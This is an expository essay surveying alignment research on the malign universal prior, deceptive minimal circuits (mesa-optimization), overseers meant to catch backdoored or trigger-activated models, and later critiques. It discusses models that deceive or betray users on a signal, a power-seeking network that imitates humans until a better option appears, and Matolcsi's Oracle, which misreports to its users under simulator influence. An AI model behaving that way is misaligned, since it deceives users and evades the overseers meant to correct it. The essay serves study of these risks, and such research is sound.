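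A discussion of human evolution led to a more useful distinction, between "upstream" and "downstream" daemons. Evolution gave people a taste for certain foods and a wish for friends because they could not have worked out how to maximize reproduction directly. A commenter, probably Dai, argued that the smallest circuit for a similar task might save computation in the same way, by pursuing useful subgoals for their own sake. It would keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer helped. Christiano, who almost certainly wrote the reply, accepted this. An optimizer of this kind is an upstream daemon. A downstream daemon solves the user's problem only as a means to its own ends, as the simulated agents in the universal prior do. Christiano's argument about deleting needless reasoning applies only to downstream daemons. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much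 easier to deal with, and testing a system in a wider range of cases should expose many of them.

A proof also faced a technical obstacle. The natural approach is to show how to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one without it. No efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is cryptographically scrambled, which Christiano thought ruled out most of the obvious strategies. A commenter correctly replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, not be efficient to find, but this does not suggest how to prove that it exists.

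### Hubinger's construction

In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues restated the problem of daemons in the language of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and introduced the word "mesa-optimization" for cases in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Evan Hubinger then took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), based on research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. He argued that a minimal circuit can deceive if it has to do some learning of its own.

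Hubinger treats a task as a set of states, a rule for where it starts, the actions available in each state, a rule for what follows each action, and a reward. A policy chooses an action in every state, and V(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. A policy counts as deceptive if there is at least one state in which it behaves deceptively. The construction then runs as follows:

1. Take a set of n tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data".
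2. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on these tasks works by searching for a good policy for the task it faces and then running that policy. Call this circuit L.
3. Assume that on one of the tasks, L's search finds and runs a deceptive policy.
4. Merge all the tasks into a single large one. It begins by picking one of the n tasks at random, with equal probability, and then follows that task's rules without ever crossing into another.
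5. A policy's score on the merged task is the sum of its scores on the n tasks, divided by n. Scoring at least B on the merged task is therefore the same requirement as in step 2, and the smallest circuit that meets it is again L.
6. The merged task includes the states in which L deceives. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The proof also does not need the circuit to search. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, and said the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible. Steps 4 to 6 are routine, so the strength of the argument depends on steps 2 and 3.

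Rohin Shah, who summarized research for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted step 2. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly, but that such a program would be faster if they had it. Minimizing computation should therefore remove the search along with the deception, leaving only the search's results. In the extreme case, the circuit could be a giant lookup table.

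Hubinger answered that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. As an invented example, if each problem takes 1,000 gates to store and a learner takes ten million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 problems. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a method much faster than following the slope down. Shah conceded that a table can't cover unlimited inputs, but expected the best circuit to be a collection of very good shortcuts rather than a general search. They disagreed about which methods are most efficient for which tasks, and neither had a proof.

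Step 3 depends on the fact that the fastest search need not return the fastest model. L is as small as possible, but nothing makes it search for small circuits. If real data mostly have simple explanations, a quick learner will choose models at least partly for their simplicity, and the worry about simplicity will then apply to the models L chooses. This is a reason to accept step 3 only for someone who already accepts Christiano's 2016 argument. Hubinger called what is missing "forwarding the guarantee", meaning some way to make a minimal circuit search only among minimal circuits.

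In June 2021, a commenter on the original question, probably Christiano, called the construction a reasonably convincing negative answer. The commenter then narrowed the question to whether the search for small circuits ever causes deception itself, or whether the cause is always something else. If it is always something else, developers might still be able to penalize computation, as long as training also encouraged any learner inside the model to do the same.

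In August 2022 a forum post disputed step 2 on practical grounds, arguing that search is not the most efficient method for modern tasks and networks. Gradient descent also doesn't look for minimal circuits, because it keeps the network's running time and memory fixed and favours small weights. The critic thought a version of Hubinger's merging argument would probably work for small weights too, so the disagreement was again about the premise about search. Hubinger had warned that his example did not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning systems. Neither he nor those who replied gave a specific task with a deceptive minimal circuit, so the construction remained conditional.

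Even a favourable answer might have been of limited use. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarizes a later argument of Hubinger's, deceptive models do use more computation than honest ones, but a bias against computation would reduce performance too much. Christiano had set out to find a safe method that could compete with its rivals.

### An overseer that knows what the model knows

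Christiano's other approach was to strengthen the overseer. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he tried to define an overseer that has all the knowledge contained in the computation it oversees, and so is never in the position of Taylor's rocket-building agent. He thought the safety of amplification depended mostly on whether a large enough team of people and assistants could be such an overseer.

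Christiano first had to define what a computation knows. One can ask the overseer what it believes, but a computation may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly. He therefore allowed any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it. If a program plays chess, one can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must think of the position. If a program prints 1 for a number, and would have printed 0 if the number were not prime, one can say that it knows the number is prime. The only restriction is that the method must not do the difficult reasoning itself. An overseer has to match the beliefs that every such method would produce.

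The definition then compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third party, such as the people deciding whether to trust the system. Let E be that party's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ those read into the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact F about E₁ and E₂,

E[X given F] = E[E₁[X] given F].

Suppose a model implies a 70 per cent chance that a bridge will fail, and the overseer, after studying the model, says 30 per cent. The overseer "dominates" the model if engineers who hear both figures settle on 30, because they believe the overseer has already accounted for the model's information. If they move to 40, they suspect that the overseer missed something, so it does not dominate the model. An overseer is "ascription universal" if it dominates every computation when given somewhat more resources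 than that computation. Christiano hoped that a fixed multiple of the computation's resources would be enough.

An overseer like this would deal with the code-checking model that passed programs with back doors. Christiano gave a similar example, in which a computation proposes a design for a computer with a back door. If the computation has information that the back door will work, the overseer has that information too and can give the design a lower score. More generally, suppose the overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the result to be, and the model takes the action with the highest reward. When the model chooses one action over another, the overseer expects the chosen action to turn out better. People who trust the overseer's beliefs over the model's must also expect it to turn out better.

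This guarantee covers only what people have reason to expect, so things may still go wrong. A computation might act on an assumption that the overseer considers silly, and turn out to be right. If developers try many computations, they may select one that is lucky in this way, so Christiano proposed that the overseer should dominate the whole training process, including the selection. Hubinger had another reason for the same requirement. Training might search for ways to betray the user and then store the results in the model's weights, much like a lookup table. An overseer that examined only the finished model would find no plotting, because the plotting would have happened during training.

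Universality also doesn't catch a model that will betray its user when it sees a particular signal, such as the factors of a number that nobody can factor yet. Before the signal appears, the model may have no belief about a betrayal for the overseer to share. Christiano wanted to combine universality with a form of adversarial training in which the attacker describes a situation where the signal has appeared and shows what the model would then do, without having to produce the signal itself. He told AI Impacts that methods like this seemed plausible to him, whereas MIRI's researchers were sure they would fail.

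The hardest computations to match are those that work for no reason anyone can state. If a model reasons from axioms, an overseer can check that the axioms explain the data and then follow the reasoning. If the model simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer has to work out which atoms make up Alice and what the simulation implies about her. In Christiano's most difficult example, a model forecasts the stock market by solving an optimization problem over a large table of numbers. The table encodes beliefs about the world, and the overseer has to discover what each row stands for. Christiano only speculated about how the overseer might do this, and he worried much more about these cases than about models that design other models.

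One commenter objected that inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour is impossible in general, as is inferring its preferences, because one must first assume how the agent falls short of being rational. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need to settle what a computation "really" believes. But it relies heavily on the word "reasonable", which he called the biggest source of informality in the definition.

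Christiano saw two ways to use a universal overseer against malign hypotheses. First, the overseer could filter them out. The simulated agents in a malign hypothesis know their own goals, so the overseer would know them too. This answers the forum objection that nobody could specify what such a filter should look for. Second, the overseer could supply the prior. If its prior is at least as good as the simulated agents' prior, their forecasts are no better than its own, and they gain little influence. In 2020 Christiano made this second idea his main approach.

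### Replacing the prior

By then Christiano described the malign universal prior as the result of a design mistake. He argued that "pick a random program" is not a very good prior, and that any intelligent agent that thinks about it can find a better one, as the simulated agents do when they make the anthropic update. A system that starts with a poor prior is therefore vulnerable to takeover by agents with better ones. Most earlier repairs kept the poor prior and tried to limit the damage. Christiano now wanted to give the system a prior so good that nothing inside it could do better, and called this "plan A".

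He thought neural networks have the same fault. A network has a built-in bias toward some patterns, which depends on details such as how training adjusts the weights. This bias acts as a prior, and it differs from the one a thoughtful person would choose. It does little harm while new questions resemble the training data, but it determines the answers when they don't.

His proposal, "learning the prior", moves that decision to people. Let D be a set of past questions x with known answers y. Let Z be a text that sets out background assumptions. People judge how plausible Z is, and also what answer to each question they would expect if Z were true. The system then looks for the Z with the highest value of

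log Prior(Z) + the sum over D of log P(y given x and Z).

This is Bayes's rule, with people supplying both the prior and the predictions. No one has to read all of D, because each judgement concerns either the text or a single question. A network learns to imitate the judgements so that the system can try many texts. Once the system has the best text, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and the network learns to answer the rest as they would.

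Suppose a town has records of 100 storms and wants to know which future storms will flood it. One candidate text states that floods follow several days of heavy rain. Another states that they follow wins by the local football team. By coincidence, the football text fits the records slightly better. People who assume it give what actually happened a probability of 95 per cent per storm, while people who assume the rain text give it 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, and lower totals are better.

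| Cost in bits | Rain | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the 100 storms | 15.2 | 7.4 |
| People's prior | 4 | 30 |
| Total with people's prior | 19.2 | 37.4 |
| Network's built-in prior | 20 | 10 |
| Total with network's prior | 35.2 | 17.4 |

The network's prior favours football, perhaps because one yes-or-no entry is easier to use than a pattern of rainfall. The network would match the records well and then fail in the next decade. People put the odds against the football theory at about a billion to one, so with their prior, rain leads by 18 bits. Football would still overtake rain if it kept up the same advantage for more than about 333 storms.

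A short text limits the system to what a person could conclude from a few pages of notes. Christiano therefore wanted Z to be as large as a library, and wanted to use amplification or debate (in which two AI systems argue before a human judge) to work out what it implied. Another model would generate the library piece by piece. He admitted that finding a good Z might be much harder than training a network on D, in which case the method would not be competitive. Still, he was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier, and no longer saw a potential obstacle that would rule out amplification and debate.

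Shah, who summarized the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, worried that training might produce a power-seeking network. Training gives a network an incentive to generalize as people do, but a power-seeking network could respond by answering as people would until it had a better option. Developers would still need a way to prevent this, and Shah thought that whatever worked might also solve the problem of unsafe priors, making the new scheme unnecessary.

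A commenter illustrated the gap with a network that trains on N answers, then answers 10N more questions from the same pool, and gives a catastrophic answer at random once in every 10N answers on average. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme did not prevent this. He had meant to reduce the problem to rare failures of that kind, which adversarial training might catch. Without a better prior, the overseer wouldn't know which answers were bad.

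A later reader asked how a safe prior could be learned by starting from one that might be malign, since whoever could exploit the old prior would have reason to corrupt the new one. Christiano's reply to the earlier commenter partly answers this, because the network only imitates human judgements on questions like those it trained on, but it does not address a malign model that waits for a rare opportunity. It is also unclear whether people's considered prior would dismiss simulators. Christiano found it absurd to infer that the world is a rational agent's dream merely because such an agent could predict it, but he admitted that the broader argument about simulations made "a mess" of his explanation.

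The idea did not become a working method. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm because so many serious questions remained open. *notes on learning the prior* later treated it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

### What became of amplification

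Christiano never expected to build amplification exactly as he had described it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he doubted the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode one could write at the time. He also thought that MIRI had "given a lot of ground" over four years on whether people could specify a good training signal, though its researchers still saw no reason why an amplified system would be aligned. By late 2020, proposals that used amplification typically paired it with other safeguards, such as regular inspection of the model or adversarial training, so the inductive argument no longer had to guarantee by itself that each new model was benign.

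Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives a critical history of the practical work there in *What just happened?* (2026). Christiano's amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling were similar proposals from around 2018 for helping people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. But their originators then worked mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models. This work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and contributed to ChatGPT.

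Ngo argues that the theory had little influence on this engineering. Christiano's case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, yet the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Ngo thinks someone who cared only about making AI more capable would have done little differently in these papers. Christiano has defended the work and thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good dialogues. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

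Systems trained with basic human feedback did not test the 2016 plan. A person scores the model's answers, as in the plan, but without the plan's many assistants or its series of increasingly capable overseers. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had left OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team. He was then at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine learning systems.

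Researchers can now run experiments on whether training produces benign models, although these experiments test how trained goals carry over to new situations, not whether simulated agents exploit a prior. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. This has reassured some researchers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

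## 2018 to 2026: whether the original argument holds

The work on circuits, overseers and priors assumed that simulated agents could dominate the universal prior, although the case for this was still an informal 2016 blog post. From 2018 on, critics went back to that post, and Christiano answered several of them at length.

### Whether manipulation would pay

The earliest critical post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments* dates from June 2018. In it, X4vier reported a strong gut feeling that Christiano was wrong but admitted having only weak reasons. One was that manipulating the prior might not be worth the agents' while. They would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find decisions worth influencing, and perhaps their own universe too, to work out which output channels to use. Rivals from equally simple universes would push the same predictions in other directions, so each would gain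 little. The agents might prefer to use their computing power for something else, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

Christiano thought the point about rivals was self-defeating. If few civilizations manipulate the prior, each one that does gets a lot of influence, so more will try. By the time so many are trying that each gains little, the prior is already malign. Suppose control of a decision is worth 100 units of resources to any civilization, an attempt uses one unit, and each civilization that tries gets a thousand times the weight of the honest hypothesis. The first to try gets nearly all 100 units. Others keep joining until about 100 civilizations are trying and each one's share is worth about one unit. By then the honest hypothesis has about one part in 100,000 of the weight.

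Christiano conceded more about the amount of computing the agents would need. They can do most of the work once and broadcast the results over many channels, but predicting some data well may require an exact simulation of history, which takes a great deal of computing. If they use an approximation that loses a thousandth of a bit of accuracy for every bit the camera records, their 33-bit lead in the earlier example would be gone after 33,000 bits, which a video camera produces in a fraction of a second. Christiano accepted that the universal prior, once conditioned on real data, might be benign for this reason. He did not think this would help people whose AI only reasons about the prior, because the AI would be no better than the agents at telling whether a simulation matched history exactly.

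This is a large concession. It leaves untouched only the part of the argument about what a limited reasoner would believe about the prior, which is close to what Kosoy said in 2016.

X4vier also found the agents' output channel unnatural, and Christiano replied that a camera is an equally unnatural thing to read from. X4vier pointed out that the argument then needs some asymmetry between the two, since locating the camera accounts for nearly all the length of the honest hypothesis. Christiano answered that the agents can choose the least awkward channel and also make the anthropic update. He added that the strongest honest competitor is probably a program that looks for important strings that someone is trying to predict with the universal prior, rather than a description of the camera. X4vier agreed, ending the exchange.

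Another reader in the thread doubted that the agents' intelligence mattered, arguing that conditioning on the data just keeps whichever programs happened to guess the right universe, the right random events within it and the right place to write. According to a reply, the agents do have to guess all of this, as Solomonoff induction does, but they can keep guessing until they find a world where someone uses an inductor for a major decision. They win if their share of the prior exceeds the share belonging to such uses. If agents hold a millionth of the prior and important uses make up a trillionth, they win by a factor of a million. The reply ignored limits on computation, which the reader thought might matter a good deal, since there may be no way to tell whether a world contains an important inductor except by running that world.

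### A rival program without agents

In July 2018 Vlad Mikulik tried to separate the core of the argument from the story about aliens. Mikulik defined a string's "intended generator" as the program that people would expect to produce it. For camera data, this is a simulation of the universe plus the location of the camera. The core claim is that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to print the string is shorter than the intended generator.

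Suppose a recording and its true continuation take 300 bits to generate, while the same recording with a certain false continuation takes 500 bits by any ordinary means. A reasoner who wants people to expect the false continuation might need only a 320-bit program to produce it. The false continuation then has 2^180 times its ordinary weight, but the true one still outweighs it by about a million to one. Mikulik was mostly convinced that the prior contains at least this kind of distortion. For the false continuation to win, the reasoner's program has to be about as short as the program for the true continuation, and for that Mikulik relied on Christiano's civilizations. Mikulik also doubted that reasoners would put much effort into the project if they thought nobody would act on the true prior.

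One reader objected that if a string is far more useful to predict than its complexity would suggest, there must be a simple reason, and that reason would give a short program that prints the string without any agents in it. Christiano disagreed, writing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, "just more important". If one string in a quadrillion is important, a predictor restricted to important strings saves about 50 bits. A program without agents could save the same amount, but only if it could define importance briefly.

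By 2018 Christiano and his critics agreed that the agents' real competitor was a program that picks out important predictions directly, which Christiano had dismissed in 2016 as too long. They also agreed that the outcome depended on constants, which nobody in the thread tried to estimate.

### Agents who cannot see the output tape

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen made the most detailed attack on the argument in 2021. He models programs as Turing machines with several tapes. The simulated universe exists on the work tapes, and the machine prints to a write-only output tape, so the output cannot affect the universe or be observed by its inhabitants. All machines with n internal states have equal weight, and their weights add up to 6/(π²n²). So for every machine that prints a one in some situation, an equally weighted machine runs the same universe and prints a zero instead.

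Cohen concluded that the inhabitants have almost no way to steer the output. They might build a monument at the most special-looking spot in their universe, but the rules for printing are independent of the rules that run the universe, so he saw no reason for the machine to read from that spot. His example was a machine with ten states that reads three tapes, each with two symbols, and so can be in 80 situations. In each it may print a zero, a one or nothing, which makes 3^80 possible printing rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If the inhabitants pick a rule at random and act on it, a correct guess takes at least 127 bits on average, however intelligent they are.

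Christiano replied with a story told from inside such a universe. Our descendants spread through space, live for an immense time and discover that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. They have simulated astronomical numbers of civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define simplicity, which seems to them a rather arbitrary choice. It would therefore be odd for their physics to be so short in that language, unless they are living inside someone's reasoning about the universal prior. They decide to use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence that person.

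The agents write the data into the outcomes of unprecedented high-energy experiments, into the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter and into signals that they send off to infinity. They also build vast numbers of cameras. They never find out whether any of this works. Each method reaches the output in only a tiny fraction of the machines that contain the agents, but the same is true of a given camera on "Old Earth". Christiano thought the fraction was far larger for a signal that experts had designed for a Turing machine to read than for a hard disk whose makers had never thought about it. The agents live later in history and in a world where more is going on, which makes their signal harder to single out, but he considered both disadvantages small.

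His reply to the symmetry between zeros and ones is convincing. Suppose the data so far are x, and the agents want the user to expect a one next. They send x followed by a one as a series of photons, using one frequency for ones and another for zeros. If the machine reads the frequencies the wrong way round, it prints the reverse of x, which contradicts the data at the first bit, so the program is ruled out before it can predict a zero after x. The ambiguity imposes a penalty of about one bit on the agents' hypothesis and the same penalty on the honest one, because a program can also read a camera the wrong way round.

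Cohen's larger count of 127 bits has a similar weakness. Most printing rules produce garbage that nobody could control and no user would feed to an inductor, so the agents can ignore them and aim at many of the others at once. During the exchange, Cohen conceded that if the inhabitants write a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output becomes slightly more likely to contain that string, so they are not completely ignorant of how to affect it. He still thought their control would be extremely limited and imprecise.

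### Trying with a probability of 1 per cent

In the story, the civilization can use fewer resources by deciding at random whether to try at all. If it tries with a probability of 1 per cent, the programs in which it tries have a hundredth of the weight they would otherwise have, a penalty of about seven bits.

Cohen thought no sensible agent would behave like this. An agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, he argued, would not flip a coin to decide whether to act as if the gamble will pay 1. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1 per cent, because the expected cost and the expected benefit fall by the same proportion. In his view, Christiano had replaced the agents' reasoning with luck, a few bits at each step, until their goals explained hardly any of what they did.

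Christiano answered that the agents' influence doesn't fall in proportion to their effort. If they outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to one, they control 99.9 per cent of the forecast. If they halve their chance of trying, they still control 99.8 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent chance of trying cuts their lead to ten to one, which still gives them 91 per cent of the forecast for a hundredth of the expected effort. The argument fails if their lead is small to begin with, or if other civilizations are competing to control the same prediction.

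Cohen also thought that attempting a treacherous turn would be suicidal. Inhabitants who believe they exist because somebody is running their program to make predictions should expect the run to end once the program prints a wrong bit. Most would want to carry on as usual, since their output must have been right so far.

Christiano replied that nobody is running these programs. The universal prior is a mathematical object, and the user's system only reasons about what is in it, so the civilization "isn't being simulated, its being imagined". This removes the threat of being switched off, but it also makes the agents' motive depend on decision theory. They have a reason to act only if the user's conclusions about them vary with what they actually do. If only a small fraction of agents think this way, the agents' side loses more bits, and Christiano acknowledged that the whole argument fails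 if none do. He thought the argument was most robust if the user's system simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit themselves to manipulation, which would give them an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment. He expected this question to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen's other main objection was that a program could make the anthropic update directly, with no agents in it, and that this program might be quite short. Both this program and the agents still have to pick out one particular camera among all the important targets. That takes the same number of bits in each case, so those bits cancel when the two are compared.

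The two men agreed that the agents control every important prediction if reaching a channel they control takes fewer bits than picking an important prediction directly, and at most a tiny fraction if it takes more. Cohen then estimated the number of bits. For each figure, he gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour's work.

| What the program needs | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
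|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Nothing has been printed before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive the user later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96, later 81 | |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

The direct program comes out ahead by 66 bits on his first figures and by 51 on the revised ones. The two decisions together account for 20 bits, which means only one civilization in a million tries to deceive a user. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

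Christiano objected more strongly to the first three rows. Cohen had allowed the direct program to search many worlds for important decisions, while the agents had to evolve in one particular world and guess how that world was read. Christiano argued that a fair comparison would also give the agents a program that searches many worlds. That program would look for a beacon, meaning whatever pattern is easiest both to specify and for civilizations to produce deliberately. He thought this search was extremely likely to be simpler than a search for important decisions. It would also mostly find civilizations that had already decided to send messages, so the penalty for that decision would largely disappear.

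Cohen agreed that this would save the agents a significant number of bits. His preliminary guess was that the two searches differed by only 8 to 15 bits, and he added that the program would also have to choose among several beacons and turn a physical signal into a string. Suppose the search for beacons takes 20 bits, ten fewer than the direct program. If the agents still need 20 bits for their two decisions, they lose by ten bits. If the decision to send data takes no bits, because the program only finds worlds where somebody chose to send data, they win by five. In either case the gap, previously 66 bits, is now smaller than the error in any single row of the table.

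The exchange ended with Cohen asking why Christiano felt that beacons were so much easier to specify than important decisions. Christiano had called the quantitative question a "blow-out" in the agents' favour and said his main uncertainty was whether any advanced civilization would want to influence the prior. Cohen had shown that there is a much better candidate for the honest program than one that locates a camera, and Christiano did not show that the agents' programs would get more weight than this candidate.

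Charlie Steiner attempted a similar comparison in 2022, under the title "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." (as given in *Malign Prior Arguments*). Steiner at first expected the agents to lose, because the complex universes they might target vastly outnumber the simple universes that could produce them. Rough estimates of the two kinds of program suggested instead that the agents would win, and Steiner accepted this with about 85 per cent confidence. Steiner's main reservation was that somebody might find a clever way to write laws of physics centred on an observer, which would make the honest hypothesis shorter.

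### Agents who cannot run the prior

The writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live inside computable programs, so they can't run the universal prior, which is uncomputable, or simulate anyone who does. Anyone they simulate must be using something else, perhaps an approximation. The agents can affect the true prior, but they can't work out what effect they want to have on it. It isn't clear that they affect the approximation, even though they can reason about it.

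Approximations make this worse in two ways. First, people who design a predictor for real use want answers quickly, so they would favour fast programs and give little weight to one that simulates a universe for billions of years. Second, if the agents simulate a user whose predictor runs the agents' own universe, they are simulating themselves, and such a simulation always runs behind. By the time they see the user's predictor read a bit from their world, that moment is in their own past and they can no longer change the bit.

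One commenter replied that people often influence a search they couldn't carry out themselves. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government. Theorists also learn a lot from idealized cases and correct for the differences later. The commenter accepted that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power should have no such problem, since nothing inside it could predict better, but real algorithms fall short of that.

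nostalgebraist answered with an analogy from fluid mechanics. Air has very little viscosity, so it seems reasonable to ignore viscosity altogether. But even a tiny amount creates a thin layer of slow air along a wing, and anyone who leaves the layer out gets the large-scale behaviour wrong. An approximate prior might differ from the ideal one in the same way. The agents in it would be modelling users with a cruder approximation, which would contain agents modelling still cruder ones, and nobody had worked out where this series leads.

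The commenter thought this was the crux, but expected the series to be harmless. A chess program has to account for its opponent's predictions of its moves, and so on without end, yet it plays quite well even if it treats moves far enough ahead as random. One can also apply Christiano's argument to a computable prior over a finite set of programs that always halt, as long as some of them contain universes with clever agents. In the same discussion, another reader suggested considering only programs shorter than some length and stopping each one after a fixed number of steps.

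These limits answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable, but not the objection about resources, because an inductor that runs every program for up to a trillion steps does far more computation than any one of those programs. Agents inside one program still can't simulate the inductor and have to predict it by abstract reasoning. The time limit also has to be very high. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out that a practical limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes so much computation. Such a limit would exclude both the honest program in Christiano's comparison and the agents' universe.

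Christiano had earlier worked on reflective oracles, which let programs reason about programs that are reasoning about them. Such an oracle answers randomly where a definite answer would be contradictory. The commenter cited these oracles as evidence that one can handle the self-reference formally. Another participant suspected that the agents could then send only noise. If they read a prediction of their own message and do the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. If they do what it predicts, many messages are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle picks. The commenter replied that the oracle might leave only two consistent messages out of 2^100, in which case 99 bits would still get through. Both thought the question needed a proper mathematical model, which neither had.

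Later in the discussion, nostalgebraist asked who the victims would be. If every reasoner lives in some computable universe and is trying to work out which one, the potential manipulators rely on the prior as much as everyone else does. They would all be better off if nobody corrupted it, and if they reason alike, each can expect the others to make the same choice. One participant replied that some agents might be more naive than the manipulators and act on the prior without asking who had shaped it. The participant at first expected sophisticated agents to leave the prior alone because nobody sensible would use it unfiltered. They then accepted nostalgebraist's point that there might also be a stable state in which everybody trusts the prior and nobody corrupts it.

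### A simpler argument about simulations

In X4vier's 2018 thread, a reader asked why agents with so much power would bother to manipulate an AI's prior when they could just persuade people that they were probably in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the malign-prior argument amounts to no more than this kind of persuasion.

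In Matolcsi's story, humans in a dispute with an alien civilization consult an Oracle, an AI that always gives its honest best prediction. They ask whether their president will be happier in ten years if they go to war or give in. The Oracle expects humans to win a war. But it reasons that simulators could use few resources to create millions of short simulations containing nothing except an Oracle at a moment like this one, so it is probably in one of them. It works out that the aliens' values are more common in the multiverse than human values, and that the simulators will probably show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in. It therefore reports that giving in is more likely to satisfy the president.

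Matolcsi blames the users for asking about probabilities instead of expected value, since a decision in the real world affects far more than one in a brief simulation. The Oracle also has different evidence from the users. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle answers that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Matolcsi applies the expected-value reasoning to himself too. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a simulation that will end when he finishes the post, but he would still refuse to bet $100 on it, because money is worth most if he isn't in a simulation.

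On this account, the universal prior matters only because nobody can count copies in an infinite universe. The copies have to be weighted somehow, and description length provides one such weighting. Under this weighting, simulators with a simple universe replace simulators with a large one in the argument, and a single simulation in a place that is easy to describe replaces a great many simulations. Matolcsi sets aside the problem of computability, since the simulators could live in a universe much like ours.

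The simpler version avoids most of the objections that Christiano's critics had raised, because nobody has to guess how a program reads its output. But Matolcsi's Oracle has to think about what it is and who might be simulating it, whereas Christiano's inductor mechanically adds up weights, so calling the original a special case goes too far. The simpler version is closer to what Kosoy wrote about Mu in 2016. The two arguments also count simulations differently. If each simulation counts equally, a trillion count a trillion times as much as one. Under the universal prior, a program needs about 40 more bits to pick out one of the trillion, so the extra copies add nothing.

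Some readers found the remaining story implausible, especially the idea that the Oracle could work out what its simulators want. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would want humans to hand power to an AI that tries to discover and serve the simulators' values, so the Oracle does not need to know those values.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Cole Wyeth, one of the sceptics in that discussion, thought all these arguments were too informal and that it is very easy to get description lengths wrong by relying on intuition. Five months later, in April 2025, Wyeth published *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

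Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai had suggested comparing the two in a simple case where both have the same laws of physics. The real Predictoria then takes

K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(location of the planet)

bits to specify, and a simulated one takes

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(location of the simulation).

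The second line doesn't describe the simulators or their plans, because these arise by themselves as Adversaria develops. Wyeth had rejected the argument because Adversaria also has to specify which planet to simulate. He finally understood from Eisenstat's explanation why this takes fewer bits for Adversaria.

Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the benign hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being's sensors. The simulators in Adversaria are interested only in decision-makers, so their hypothesis includes this restriction without extra bits. People would not overlook the fact that their data come from a thinking being's sensors, so Wyeth no longer assumes that they should take simulators as seriously as the prior does.

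Wyeth compares the inductor to a dualist who is so amazed to be a conscious being and not a rock that he concludes a conscious creator must have wanted a conscious being. A reasoner that expected to be running inside a robot would not be surprised to find itself there, and would have less reason to infer a creator.

The agents' advantage may be small, however. An honest program could define intelligence by running Adversaria's physics and identifying what fills that universe. Defining intelligence therefore can't take many more bits than specifying Adversaria, so the advantage can't be large. This argument generalizes the point Cohen had made with his direct program, and it is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that the advantage is overwhelming.

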